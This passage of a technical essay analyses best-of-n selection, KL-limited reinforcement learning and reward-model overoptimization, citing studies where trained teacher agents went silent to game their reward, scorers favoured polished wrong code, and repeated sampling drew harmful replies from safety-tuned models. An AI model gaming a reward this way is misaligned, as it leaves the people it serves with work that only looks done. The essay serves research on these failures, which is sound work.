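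The calculation also assumes that the agent falls silent nearly every time, which the 10-nat agents did not do. If an agent fell silent in only half its conversations, the same conclusion would follow only if people did so in fewer than one in about two billion. Teachers may well stay silent throughout a conversation that rarely, but this is much harder to judge by intuition than a rate of one in 22,000.

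### What 10 nats means for sampling

Best-of-n reaches a divergence of 10 nats at about 60,000 samples and 20 nats at about 1.3 billion. If Mixtral alone produced a silent teacher in one conversation out of 22,000, and silence scored highest, best-of-60,000 would return a silent teacher 93% of the time. But Cohen and colleagues did not try best-of-n or report how often Mixtral is silent without training. If the 20-nat agents were silent nearly every time, Mixtral's own rate of silence must be at least about one in 485 million. At that minimum rate, best-of-60,000 would return a silent teacher about once in 8,000 attempts.

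As the example of the insulting notes showed, a KL limit lets a process make much rarer outputs common than best-of-n can at the same divergence, provided it behaves normally the rest of the time. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, give the approximate cost. Raising an output from probability q to a small share α, where α is much larger than q, takes about α log(α/q) nats. The next table uses the exact formula for a budget of 10 nats:

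| Share of the final outputs | Rarest output that can reach it under a 10-nat limit | Rarest output that can reach it under best-of-60,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 in 26,000 | 1 in 13,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 1.9 billion | 1 in 87,000 |
| 10% | about 1 in 10⁴⁵ | 1 in 570,000 |
| 1% | about 1 in 10⁴³⁷ | 1 in 6 million |

The two methods differ greatly when a behavior can cause a disaster by appearing only occasionally, but they are similar when one behavior takes over completely, as silence nearly did.

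As an example, Kwa and colleagues used a search program to find strings of tokens that a reward model rated highly but the chatbot Llama 2 would almost never write. The highest-rated string had a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁸² under Llama 2, yet an agent that produced it 1% of the time would have a divergence of only 13.35 nats. Best-of-n has the same divergence at about 1.7 million samples but would essentially never draw the string. Even reinforcement learning would have gained little from the string, because producing it 1% of the time would raise the average reward by only 0.026, much less than the agent could gain by other means at the same divergence.

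Part of the difference comes from how each method uses the scores. When training subtracts a penalty of β times the KL divergence, the best policy multiplies each output's probability by a factor proportional to e^(score/β), as Beirami and colleagues note. An extremely high score can therefore produce an extremely large factor. Best-of-n uses only the ranking, so the margin by which an output wins doesn't affect its probability. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) bounds best-of-n on a family of measures called the Rényi divergences, some of which give much more weight to large density ratios than KL divergence does. None of these bounds exceeds log n.

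*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) cites proofs that best-of-n comes close to the best policy under a KL limit when rewards are bounded and certain regularity conditions hold. These results are asymptotic, however. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026), for example, measures the divergence between the two methods per unit of output length, as outputs grow longer and the number of samples grows exponentially with their length. Two methods can be close by that measure and still treat a particular rare output very differently, just as the teacher stopped talking despite a small divergence per token.

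Reinforcement learning can also reach rare behavior gradually, which independent sampling cannot. An agent that gets slightly more reward after one empty turn will leave more turns empty, so it will more often try two in a row and learn from the result. It can eventually reach a completely silent conversation without ever drawing one from the original imitator, whereas best-of-n has to find the whole conversation in a single draw.

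Cohen and colleagues' agents had less freedom than the table allows. Their program counted each conversation's own log density ratio against the limit, so staying close to Mixtral in ordinary conversations did not leave more room for a strange one. A conversation with a log density ratio of exactly 10 nats was about 22,000 times as likely under the agent as under Mixtral. This per-conversation limit is closer to the fixed limit of best-of-n than to an ordinary KL penalty, so the experiment is more relevant to sampling than its use of reinforcement learning might suggest.

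### From the idealized learner to real models

Solomonoff induction explicitly keeps every program under consideration, including absurd ones, which real language models don't do. Cohen and colleagues reply that if extremely careful reasoning leads to a problem, people should be wary of the same problem as real systems reason more carefully. In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) cite several studies of large neural networks' preference for simple explanations and suggest that Solomonoff induction idealizes this preference. That makes the theorem relevant to real networks but doesn't show that its numbers apply to them. A network might give a sudden switch to reward seeking much less probability than 2^(−Δ), or much more if it had already learned the idea from its training text.

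A related result holds without the idealized learner. In an example from *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025), the inputs are whole numbers, the answers are 0 or 1, and a learner can get full marks without any training. Yet for any amount of training data, there is a distribution of inputs on which every learner can have an infinite expected divergence from some demonstrator who also gets full marks. This happens because of inputs the learner has never seen. If the demonstrator always answers 1 to such an input and the learner gives 0 any probability, the divergence is infinite.

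This supports the claim that no learner can rule out non-demonstrator behavior in new situations. It also shows that departing from the demonstrator can be harmless, since the learner still gets the maximum score. The danger depends on which behaviors the leftover probability falls on and which ones the scorer rewards.

The survey *Learning from Observation* (2025) describes a similar problem in practice. It calls behavior cloning very fragile because the learner may invent actions in situations the demonstrations don't cover and then drift further from the expert. These actions could be clumsy rather than simple or reward-seeking, so the survey supports the premise about unfamiliar situations more than the rest of the argument.

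A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *how load bearing is kl divergence from a known good base* suspects that a KL penalty mostly works sentence by sentence. It would keep the text natural, but a model could still write beautiful paragraphs that lead up to blatant cheating. This intuition isn't backed by an experiment. The outcome it describes is more worrying than a teacher who never speaks, because a reader would notice the silence.

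The teacher experiment also resembles some current training methods more closely than others. In *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training, Lambert notes that reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards also uses regularization but follows different best practices. Results from a fixed budget of 10 or 20 nats therefore do not carry over directly to every leading model.

### Treating novelty as a warning

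Cohen and colleagues' remedy is an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain. Ebtekar and Cohen's later design drops the KL limit. When something simple and unprecedented happens, it hands control to a trusted mentor, who may be a person.

Their agent receives rewards between 0 and 1 but believes that a reward as low as −L is possible, where L is a large number. In familiar circumstances, long experience of good rewards makes it confident that they will continue. After an unprecedented event, it cannot rule out that every later reward will be −L. Even if this is unlikely, a large enough L lowers the agent's expected reward below −1, and the mentor takes over. As in Theorem 1, past data cannot refute a rule that takes effect only after a new event, but here the rule makes the agent cautious instead of allowing it to seek reward.

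Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if L is at least 2^(K(E)+C), where C is a constant, the reward-seeking part of the agent never triggers the event E before a mentor has done so. This threshold is about a billion when K(E) + C = 30, and it doubles with each additional bit. They also prove that the agent eventually performs at least about as well as its best mentor almost all the time, while calling on mentors less and less often.

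Nobody can run this agent exactly, because it also relies on Solomonoff induction. Ebtekar and Cohen report no experiments. The guarantee assumes that the mentors never trigger the bad event themselves. The agent might also build a successor that lacks the same restraint and that a mentor might be unable to stop. Because the agent does not distinguish good surprises from bad ones, a large enough L prevents it from being the first to achieve something beyond its mentors' abilities.

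## What the scorer picks out at the top

An imitator's tail errors matter after selection only if the scorer ranks them highly. The limits on best-of-n given so far cover the worst case, in which the scorer ranks errors above everything else. If the scorer ranks errors low, selection removes them, and the selected output is more human-like than a single sample.

### One error rate, two outcomes

Suppose one in 1,000 of the imitator's samples is something no human would write, and the scores of the rest follow a bell curve (a normal distribution) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 (a measure of how widely scores spread). About one in 740 of those human-like samples then scores above 3.

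A scorer trained on few such errors may score them erratically. Suppose it gives them the same average score as human outputs but three times the spread. Errors with very low scores are never chosen, so they do no harm. But an error now has a 16% chance of scoring above 3, compared with 0.13% for a human output. Errors therefore make up about 10% of all outputs above 3 and 74% of those above 4. On average, it takes about 660 samples to find an output above 3 and about 8,000 to find one above 4.

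If the errors have the usual spread but score two points lower on average, selection nearly eliminates them. The table gives the share of high-scoring outputs that are errors in both cases, and in a third case that combines the two:

| Outputs included | Errors have three times the spread | Errors average two points lower | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Score above 2 | 1.1% | 1 in 720,000 | 0.4% |
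| Score above 3 | 10.5% | 1 in 4.7 million | 3.4% |
| Score above 4 | 74% | 1 in 32 million | 42% |

The winner of best-of-n doesn't always reach a given score, so its error rates differ slightly from these shares. With the wider spread, best-of-660 returns an error 9.5% of the time, below the worst-case limit of 48%, and best-of-8,000 does so about 56% of the time. When errors average two points lower, best-of-10 cuts the error rate from one in 1,000 to about one in 88,000.

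The last column shows that a low average score doesn't always keep a type of sample from being chosen. The friend who reads the thank-you notes might dislike most notes with invented memories and still find a few of them the most touching of all.

### Average and spread

The same competition occurs between right and wrong answers. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, point out that best-of-n succeeds only when the highest-scoring right answer beats the highest-scoring wrong one. If scores are normally distributed, the highest of m scores is roughly

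average + spread × √(2 log m).

The average stays fixed as m grows, while the factor multiplying the spread keeps increasing. With enough samples, the kind of answer with the larger spread therefore gets the top score, whatever its average.

Going from one sample to two improves accuracy if a right answer outscores a wrong one more than half the time. If wrong answers also have the larger spread, accuracy first rises and then falls toward zero. Yano and colleagues estimate that the best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at about

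n = exp(d² / 2g²),

where d is the right answers' lead in average score and g is the difference in spread. With a lead of 2 and a difference of 0.5, this gives about 3,000 samples. With a difference of 1, it gives only seven. The formula ignores how common each kind of answer is, so it is misleading for rare errors. In the first case in the table, it would put the crossover at a single sample.

Yano and colleagues used six reward models to score an existing collection of answers to problems in mathematics, formal proof and programming. The collection has 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairings of a problem with a language model. Right answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. In some settings, accuracy fell as n increased. In others it kept rising, but often much more slowly than it would have with a perfect checker.

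This is direct evidence that reward models can have the dangerous combination of a good average and a bad spread. But the evidence concerns wrong answers, which are much more common than tail errors and are also produced by people.

### The value of best-of-n, rank by rank

A single formula covers all these cases. As before, let u be the share of the imitator's outputs that a given output outranks. Let Q(u) be the average quality of outputs at that rank. The average quality of what best-of-n returns is then

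V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · nuⁿ⁻¹ du.

The factor nuⁿ⁻¹ is the density ratio from the derivation of the KL formula. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) builds its analysis on this formula, which it credits to earlier work. As the number of samples n grows, the factor quickly concentrates selection at the very top of the ranking. With 64 samples, the winner comes from the top 1% nearly half the time.

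"Quality" can be any property of an output, including whether a human would have produced it. In the thank-you note example, the friend ranks every invented holiday in the top 1%. If Q(u) is 1 for the bottom 99% and 0 for the top 1%, the chance of a genuine note is V(n) = 0.99ⁿ, which matches the earlier table.

An additional sample changes the result only if it beats the current winner, and quality then changes by the difference in Q between their two ranks. Gui and colleagues use this to prove that average quality, V(n), can start to fall only if Q falls somewhere, and that V(n) has no more peaks and troughs than Q. Suppose quality equals rank up to the 99th percentile and is zero above it. Average quality is then 0.49 with one sample and peaks at 0.81 with about ten. It drops to 0.36 with 100 because most of the winners then come from the top 1%, the only outputs the scorer gets wrong.

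If quality runs from 0 to 1, a fault confined to the top fraction δ of the scorer's ranking changes V(n) by at most nδ. For example, a fault in only the top millionth would change the result of a test with 1,000 samples by at most 0.001. Gui and colleagues prove that, for this reason, no test up to a given number of samples can rule out a decline at larger numbers.

### Three kinds of scoring error

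Whether Q falls at the top depends on what kind of errors the scorer makes. Gui and colleagues treat each score as the output's true quality plus a random error. They assume that quality has a maximum and that the error doesn't depend on quality.

Suppose half the outputs are good, with quality 1, and half are bad, with quality 0. To score 10, a good output needs an error of 9 and a bad one needs an error of 10. The probability that an output scoring 10 is good therefore depends on how much rarer an error of 10 is than an error of 9. The next table gives this probability for three distributions of error. The Laplace distribution has tails that shrink exponentially. Student's t with three degrees of freedom produces extreme values much more often.

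| Score | Normal errors | Laplace errors | Student's t errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 92.4% | 73.1% | 74.6% |
| 5 | 98.9% | 73.1% | 68.5% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 73.1% | 60.1% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 73.1% | 51.0% |

With normal errors, each additional point of error reduces the probability by a larger factor than the last, so a higher score is always better evidence of quality. Best-of-n therefore keeps improving toward the best possible quality as n grows. With Laplace errors, each additional point reduces the probability by the same factor, and the quality of the chosen sample levels off. With heavy-tailed errors such as Student's t, an enormous error is almost as likely as a slightly smaller one. An extreme score is then almost no evidence of quality, and the average quality of the chosen sample falls back to that of a single random sample.

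Kwa and colleagues proved a similar contrast in 2024. They considered a system that accepts only outputs scoring above a threshold, as that threshold rises without limit. If the scoring error is heavy-tailed and true quality has sufficiently lighter tails, the accepted outputs end up no better than average. If the error has light enough tails and quality has no maximum, their average quality rises without limit. Both results require the error to be independent of quality, which Kwa and colleagues think is probably untrue of real reward models.

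Gui and colleagues simulated selection from up to 512 samples, pairing each of nine error distributions with six levels of correlation between score and quality. In 24 of the 54 combinations, all with heavy-tailed errors, quality eventually declined as the number of samples grew. A more accurate scorer delayed the decline but did not prevent it. With the heaviest tails, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak in quality from 12 samples to 32. Two milder heavy-tailed distributions produced no clear decline within 512 samples, although the theory predicts one eventually.

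A small share of heavy-tailed errors is also enough to bring the results back to the average eventually, and a smaller share only delays this. A scorer that nearly always makes modest errors and very rarely makes a wild one would therefore pass most tests but still fail with enough samples.

### When the worst outputs get the most erratic scores

Selection can also push quality below average. Gui and colleagues prove that if the scorer's errors are normally distributed but vary most for the worst outputs, best-of-n converges on those outputs. In their simulation of this case with the largest decline, quality fell below that of a random sample. In another case where quality declined, the scorer still ranked 82.8% of output pairs correctly, so accuracy on typical pairs is weak evidence of accuracy at the top of the ranking.

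This result is the most relevant to an imitator's tail errors. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) observes that developers usually train a reward model on typical outputs. Its scores may be least reliable for outputs unlike those it was trained on, which would include many tail errors. But a scorer that is unreliable on strange outputs may still score them all low, as in the second column of the first table. The theory doesn't determine whether it does, so researchers have to measure it.

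### Failures in real scorers

Researchers knew about the problem before they had these formulas. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton named it overoptimization in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). According to Kwa and colleagues' summary, Gao and his colleagues found that true performance starts to fall if the KL divergence from the original model grows too large. Later studies have examined how often this happens and with which scorers.

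Gui and colleagues examined public collections with 32 answers to each question, written by four chat models. The questions covered mathematics, graduate-level science, general knowledge, instruction-following and Python programming. Thirteen reward models scored the answers, giving 65 combinations of scorer and task. In 59 of them, the highest-scoring eighth of the answers was at least as accurate as the average answer, and the six exceptions were all in programming.

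One of those six scorers, Eurus-7B, did best with two samples and had lost 5.9 percentage points of accuracy by 32. Three others lowered accuracy significantly from the start, and by 32 samples the loss was 7.6 to 17.1 points.

The wrong programs that these scorers ranked highly were about 13% longer than other wrong programs. They were also more likely to be valid Python and to define the requested function, and less likely to include examples or tests. Like the invented holiday, they were wrong but looked polished. Gui and colleagues caution that these features only describe the highly ranked programs and don't explain why the scorers ranked them highly.

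The failures at the top are less surprising given that four of the six scorers were poor judges of code in general, ranking a correct program above an incorrect one less than half the time. Their performance also depended on which model wrote the programs. Eurus-7B's top choices were 13.0 points more accurate than average among programs by Llama 3 8B, but 12.7 points less accurate than average among programs by Claude 3 Haiku. A scorer's results on one model's samples may therefore not carry over to another's.

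Gui and colleagues also tested larger sets, with 256 answers to each of 1,819 mathematics problems. Accuracy did not decline significantly with any of four reward models when they were given both the question and the answer. It did decline with one model when the experimenters gave it only the answer, presented as if a user had written it. In that test, accuracy peaked at four samples and was 6.0 points lower at 256. Accuracy no longer declined significantly when the experimenters restored the usual chat format and replaced the question with a placeholder. The unfamiliar format may therefore have mattered more than the missing question.

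These results are encouraging for moderate selection with current scorers. They don't cover the much larger sample sizes at which very rare outputs appear. Nearly all the answers also came from models further trained as assistants, which may make different errors than a pure imitator would.

Kwa and colleagues checked directly for heavy tails in the scores of two reward models. Each model scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and the larger one, Starling 7B-alpha, also scored 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The scores mostly looked normally distributed, although Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. Kwa and colleagues took this as a sign that the scorers' errors have light tails too.

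However, Starling 7B-alpha is also among the scorers that failed in programming, where selecting from 32 samples lowered accuracy by 16.5 points. So a normal-looking distribution of scores doesn't guarantee that the top scores go to good outputs. Gui and colleagues also found, more generally, that the spread of scores at the top poorly predicted where limiting n would help. The accuracy of the top-ranked answers predicted this very well, and ordinary ranking accuracy did almost as well.

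### Coverage

The scorer's average error on the imitator's ordinary samples also limits its average error on the selected ones. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, let ε² be the average squared difference between score and true quality over the ordinary samples. Best-of-n makes any output at most n times as likely, so among selected outputs the average squared error is at most nε² and the average size of the error is at most √n · ε. If ε is 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, this limit is 0.1 for 100 samples. For 10,000 samples it is 1, which guarantees nothing because errors on this scale can't exceed 1.

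More samples also help, because they are more likely to include a good output. How many are necessary depends on coverage. Take some better policy, such as the behavior of a careful expert. Its coverage coefficient C is the average, over the expert's outputs, of how many times as likely the expert is to produce each one as the imitator is. A low coefficient means that the imitator often produces what the expert would. With quality between 0 and 1, Huang and colleagues prove that, once n is large enough relative to C, best-of-n falls short of the expert by at most a constant times

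C · log(1/ε)/n + √n · ε.

As n increases, the first term shrinks and the second grows, so an intermediate number of samples is best. With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, that number is a few hundred, up to a constant factor. Huang and colleagues also prove that the second term is unavoidable for some scorers. In one of their experiments on school mathematics problems, accuracy rose and then fell as n increased, while the reward model's scores kept rising.

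Suppose a scorer is perfect except that it gives full marks to a worthless 0.1% of the samples. Its average squared error is only 0.001, so a developer who looked only at that figure would consider it excellent. Yet best-of-1,000 with this scorer returns a worthless output at least 63% of the time.

This approach is more pessimistic than that of Gui and colleagues because it allows the errors to fall wherever they do the most damage. If the errors are normal and independent of quality, the quality of best-of-n's choices never declines as n grows, although the formula above still allows for a decline. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds may be conservative.

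Sriraman and Block object that squared error is the wrong measure, since doubling every score changes the squared error without changing the winner. They instead count how often the scorer and the true ranking disagree about a pair of typical samples. They also judge the result by how often it beats a fresh sample, rather than by its average quality. By these measures, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is as good as any method that samples and scores. But they agree that it picks bad outputs when n is too large. The dispute is therefore about how good best-of-n can be when n is well chosen, and both papers propose altered selection rules to prevent the decline at large n.

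### Quality is not likeness

Most of these studies measure whether an answer is correct or how good it is, not whether a human would have written it. A drop in accuracy is therefore not evidence that selection has found non-human behavior, and a rise is not evidence that behavior is human-like. An overconfident programmer might submit a polished program that fails its tests, and a correct proof could be one that no person would have devised.

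People can also prefer answers they find less human-like. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) had 100 annotators compare AI answers with real answers from an online platform. They judged the AI's direct answers less human-like in 93.3% of comparisons but preferred them in 60.4%. A scorer trained on such preferences would favor the less human-like answer more often than not.

Being preferred and seeming human-like need not conflict, however. A method for bringing AI answers closer to real ones won 67.4% of the preference comparisons, and its answers seemed more human-like than the real ones in 31.1%, compared with 6.7% for direct answers. Annotators judged preference and human-likeness on the same screen, so one judgment may have influenced the other.

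Reward models show the same tendency. Lee, Tack and Shin (2024) found in *ReMoDetect* that an ordinary reward model can detect AI text because it scores chatbots' writing higher than people's. A random story by GPT-4 outscored a random human story 92.8% of the time, and the average across stories, news and biomedical writing was 79.0%. The gap was smaller for text by biology experts than for stories and essays, and a larger reward model separated human from chatbot writing better than a smaller one of the same family. *Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Text via Implicit Reward Model* (2026) also treats a higher score as a sign of machine writing, using a scorer built from an instruction-trained model and its base model.

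Best-of-n is risky because the scorer would pick out any chatbot-style text among an imitator's samples. If both kinds of story had normally distributed scores with equal spread, a figure of 92.8% would mean that chatbot stories score about 2.1 standard deviations higher on average. An imitator that wrote like a chatbot only 1% of the time would then score more than three standard deviations above the human average on about one sample in 320, and 57% of those high-scoring samples would be chatbot-style.

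Lee and colleagues did not test selection, and their machine text came from models that developers had already trained to please people. A direct test would apply best-of-n to a base model and measure whether selection makes the text easier for detectors or readers to identify as machine-written. The studies of reward models as detectors give a reason to expect this effect, but they don't measure it.

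Whether the top-scored text passes as human may also depend on whether a person or a program is judging it. In *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled* (2019), Ippolito and Callison-Burch compared several ways of drawing words from a language model and concluded that improvements had mostly made the text better at fooling people, while introducing statistical oddities that programs detect easily. *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (2025) reports that too much variety leads to nonsense and too little leads to repetition that feels artificial. Those studies varied how the program draws words and did not choose among finished texts, but a scorer that favors a narrow range of text could reduce variety in a similar way.

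The quantile formula suggests a more direct approach, which is to measure Q(u), the share of outputs at each rank that a human might have written. In the example where errors have three times the spread, an experimenter could score 63,000 samples and set aside the 95 or so that score above 3, about ten of which would be errors. Checking 95 outputs is not much work, but deciding whether any person would have written each one could be very difficult.

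### Scorers that look for human text

If the aim is to stay human-like, the obvious scorer is a classifier trained to distinguish human text from the imitator's samples. If it is trained on equal numbers of each and is perfect, the odds it gives that a text is human equal the text's probability under the demonstrator divided by its probability under the imitator. Suppose we draw many samples from the imitator and choose one at random in proportion to its odds. The distribution of the chosen text approaches the demonstrator's as the number of samples grows, provided the imitator can produce everything the demonstrator does. This procedure never returns something no human would write, because its odds are zero.

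Best-of-n with the same classifier would also avoid such errors, but it would overcorrect in other ways. The imitator described earlier mentions the weather in one letter in 10,000, while people do so in one in 100. The classifier therefore gives those letters odds of 100 to 1 of being human-written. If it ranks them first, best-of-1,000 returns one 9.5% of the time, more than nine times as often as people write one. Always picking the most human-looking sample thus preserves the guarantee that a person might have written it, but doesn't keep the frequencies typical of people.

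Deng, Bakhtin and colleagues tested the proportional version in *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text Generation* (2020). They trained classifiers to distinguish real continuations of news articles and books from continuations by a language model. To write each 40-token continuation, they drew 10,000 samples from the model and picked one with probability proportional to the classifier's odds that it was real.

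Readers compared continuations of 333 news passages. They preferred text chosen with the better classifiers to text from ordinary language models for about 56% to 60% of passages. With the weakest classifier, the difference was not significant. Readers still preferred the real continuation to the best classifier-selected one for 55% of passages. Readers were choosing the better continuation, so these results again measure quality rather than how human the text seemed.

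Another of their tests comes closer to measuring how human-like the text is. Like the later work by Cao and colleagues, it compares the average log-probability a model gives its own samples with the average it gives real text. The gap was 21.6 for the original language model and 6.2 for the model combined with the classifier. The selected text also repeated itself slightly less than the model's ordinary text, though still more than human writing. Selection made the output more human-like on these measures, even though it used enough samples that a bad scorer could have done great harm.

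*Residual Energy-Based Models for Text* (Bakhtin, Deng and colleagues, 2020) found that classifiers can reliably distinguish model text from real text when they have access to the model's training data, and somewhat less reliably without it. *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (2025) used a classifier for best-of-n selection. Each model wrote 20 replies to a message, and the study kept the one that the classifier was most likely to mistake for human writing. Even in the best-performing setups, AI and human replies still showed statistically significant differences in topic.

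Deng and colleagues explain that their method works mostly by making the language model's worst samples less likely. It can't supply good text that the model hardly ever writes, and with a poor model it would need an impractical number of samples. An earlier study they cite found that such a classifier is not robust to random changes in the text. The classifier learns to recognize the model's usual mistakes, so it may give a high score to a mistake the model rarely makes.

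## How rare outputs surface as samples multiply

A scorer can favor an error only if one of the samples contains it. If each sampled reply to a query shows a behavior with probability p, the behavior appears at least once in n independent samples with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call p the query's elicitation probability in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. When p is one in 10,000, the behavior has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in about 30,000 samples.

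A tester can also use the formula in reverse. If 10,000 samples contain no instance of a behavior, its elicitation probability is probably below three in 10,000, because a higher probability would have produced an instance at least 95% of the time. Someone who later draws a million samples could still see about 300 instances.

### Right answers that turn up late

Some of a model's rare outputs are good. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew up to 10,000 samples per problem from a range of language models and measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one sample is right. On the mathematics dataset MATH, the coverage of Pythia-160M, a small base model, rose from 0.27% with one sample per problem to 57% with 10,000.

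Some of those successes may be lucky guesses, because the experimenters checked only the final answer. A program that guessed whole numbers up to 1,000 at random would almost certainly guess the right one within 10,000 tries.

This result bears on the dispute about selection because the Pythia models are pure imitators. Correct solutions are rare in Pythia-160M's output but common in the textbooks and forums where people write about mathematics, so a scorer that found the properly reasoned solutions would make the output more like the human writing the model imitates. Some of an imitator's rare outputs are errors that no human would make, but others show human skills that the model has learned badly.

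In the same study, none of the eight Pythia models solved any problem in CodeContests, a collection of competitive programming problems, even with 10,000 samples per problem. Brown and colleagues suspect that these models were trained on too little code. The models gave correct solutions a nonzero probability, but it was too low for one to appear in that many samples.

Drawing a right answer is also much easier than recognizing it. On MATH, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model tuned to follow instructions, raised its coverage (the share of problems with at least one right sample) from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.4% with 10,000. Brown and colleagues then tried to pick out the right answers by majority vote and with a reward model. Over the same range, the largest improvement any of these methods made in the share of problems answered correctly was from 40.5% to 41.4%. A rare error could similarly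 go unselected, unless the scorer happened to favor it.

### Why the rise often follows a power law

For a single query, the chance that n samples all miss the behavior shrinks exponentially as n grows. Across a collection of queries, the share that have not yet shown the behavior often shrinks much more slowly. Each tenfold increase in samples might only halve it. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, attribute the difference to how the probability of eliciting the behavior varies from query to query.

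Each query has a probability p of producing the behavior in a single sample. After n samples, most queries with p well above 1/n have produced it at least once, and most with p well below 1/n have not. The share of queries that have not produced it is therefore roughly the share with p below 1/n.

Suppose that near zero, the density of elicitation probabilities across queries is C·p^(b−1), where C and b are positive constants. Adding up this density from zero to 1/n gives (C/b)·n^(−b), so the untouched share falls as a power of n. The exact calculation averages (1 − p)ⁿ over all queries. For large n it gives

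untouched share ≈ C · Γ(b) · n^(−b),

where Γ(b), the gamma function, is a fixed number for any given b. If b is 1, the density is flat near zero, and ten times as many samples leave a tenth as many queries untouched. If b is 0.3, the density rises steeply toward zero, and ten times as many samples only halve the untouched share.

The next table compares two collections of queries with the same average elicitation probability, 23%. In one, every query has that probability. In the other, the probabilities range from 0 to 1 with density 0.3·p^(−0.7), so many are tiny.

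| Samples per query | Untouched share, all queries alike | Untouched share, many tiny probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 44.1% |
| 100 | under 1 in a billion | 22.5% |
| 1,000 | practically zero | 11.3% |
| 10,000 | practically zero | 5.7% |

Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse, that under mild conditions a power law with exponent b can appear only if the density near zero is proportional to p^(b−1). (Their theorems concern the negative logarithm of the average success rate, which nearly equals the untouched share once that share is small.) The Pythia models' results on 128 MATH problems fit this account. The failure rate fell exponentially on each problem and as a power law on average, and the single-sample success rates piled up near zero as the theorem requires. Published attacks that rely on many samples show the same rise, except against Llama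 3 8B, where the failure rate fell faster than any power law because none of the queries had a very small chance of success.

The power law depends on the set of queries as well as the model. Schaeffer and colleagues conjecture that it appears partly because benchmark designers choose problems of varying difficulty and partly because researchers pay more attention to neat patterns. Nobody has shown that errors no human would make are spread across queries in this way.

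Forecasters want to predict results at 10,000 samples from far fewer, but small samples cannot distinguish a tiny probability from zero. Schaeffer and colleagues fit a curve to the whole distribution of success rates and use the share of queries with no successes to estimate how much of the distribution lies near zero. On artificial data with a known exponent, their relative error was about a tenth of what they got by fitting a straight line to the success rates on logarithmic scales. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, also fit a flexible distribution of success rates, and they use more of their samples on the harder problems. Both methods must assume a shape for the part of the distribution that nobody has sampled.

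### Ten thousand replies from safety-tuned models

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used repeated sampling to look for harmful replies. They took 313 harmful requests from a standard safety benchmark and gave them, unaltered, to five models whose developers had trained them to refuse such requests. For each request they collected 10,000 random samples and one greedy reply, in which the model always takes the most probable next token. They used a smaller language model to classify which replies were harmful.

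| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last four models would look almost equally safe in a test with one reply per request, but repeated sampling shows large differences between them. In 10,000 attempts at each request, Olmo-3-7B never gave a harmful reply to about 257 of the 313 requests, compared with only about 81 for Llama-3.1-8B.

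Both the sampling method and the number of samples vary in the table, so part of the rise could come from switching from greedy replies to random sampling. But the number of affected requests kept growing as the experimenters drew more samples, which the switch alone cannot explain.

Angell and colleagues also had another language model reword the requests without trying to make them more effective. The rewordings often changed the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. A low rate measured on one wording is therefore weak evidence that the rate is low on another.

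These results are good evidence that an ordinary number of samples can include outputs a model very rarely produces. They are much weaker evidence that such outputs depart from human behavior, because people also write harmful text, and the training data contains plenty of it. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* that many freshly trained models produce undesirable outputs frequently, and that these become rare only after developers train the models further. Some of a tuned model's rare outputs may therefore be ones its base model produced often. Selecting those would move the output back toward the human data.

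A pure imitator's rare outputs, such as invented holidays and garbled sentences, come instead from imperfect learning, and nobody trained the model to avoid them. The 10,000-sample results don't measure how common such errors are, but the same arithmetic determines how soon they appear.

### False alarms from the judge

If a test flags a request when a judge labels any one of 10,000 replies harmful, a very small error rate in the judge can dominate the result. A judge that mislabels one harmless reply in 10,000 would cause the test to flag 63% of requests, even if the model never wrote anything harmful.

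Angell and colleagues' judge scores each reply 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and they count 0.75 and above as harmful. They acknowledge that such judges make mistakes that can distort their estimates. Their results limit how often the judge could wrongly flag harmless replies, assuming it does so at the same rate for every model and request. Olmo-3-7B had replies flagged for 17.9% of requests. Even if all of those were false alarms, the rate could be only about 2 in 100,000 replies, because a higher rate would have flagged more requests. At that rate, Llama-3.1-8B would still have given truly harmful replies to about 68% of requests, compared with the reported 74%.

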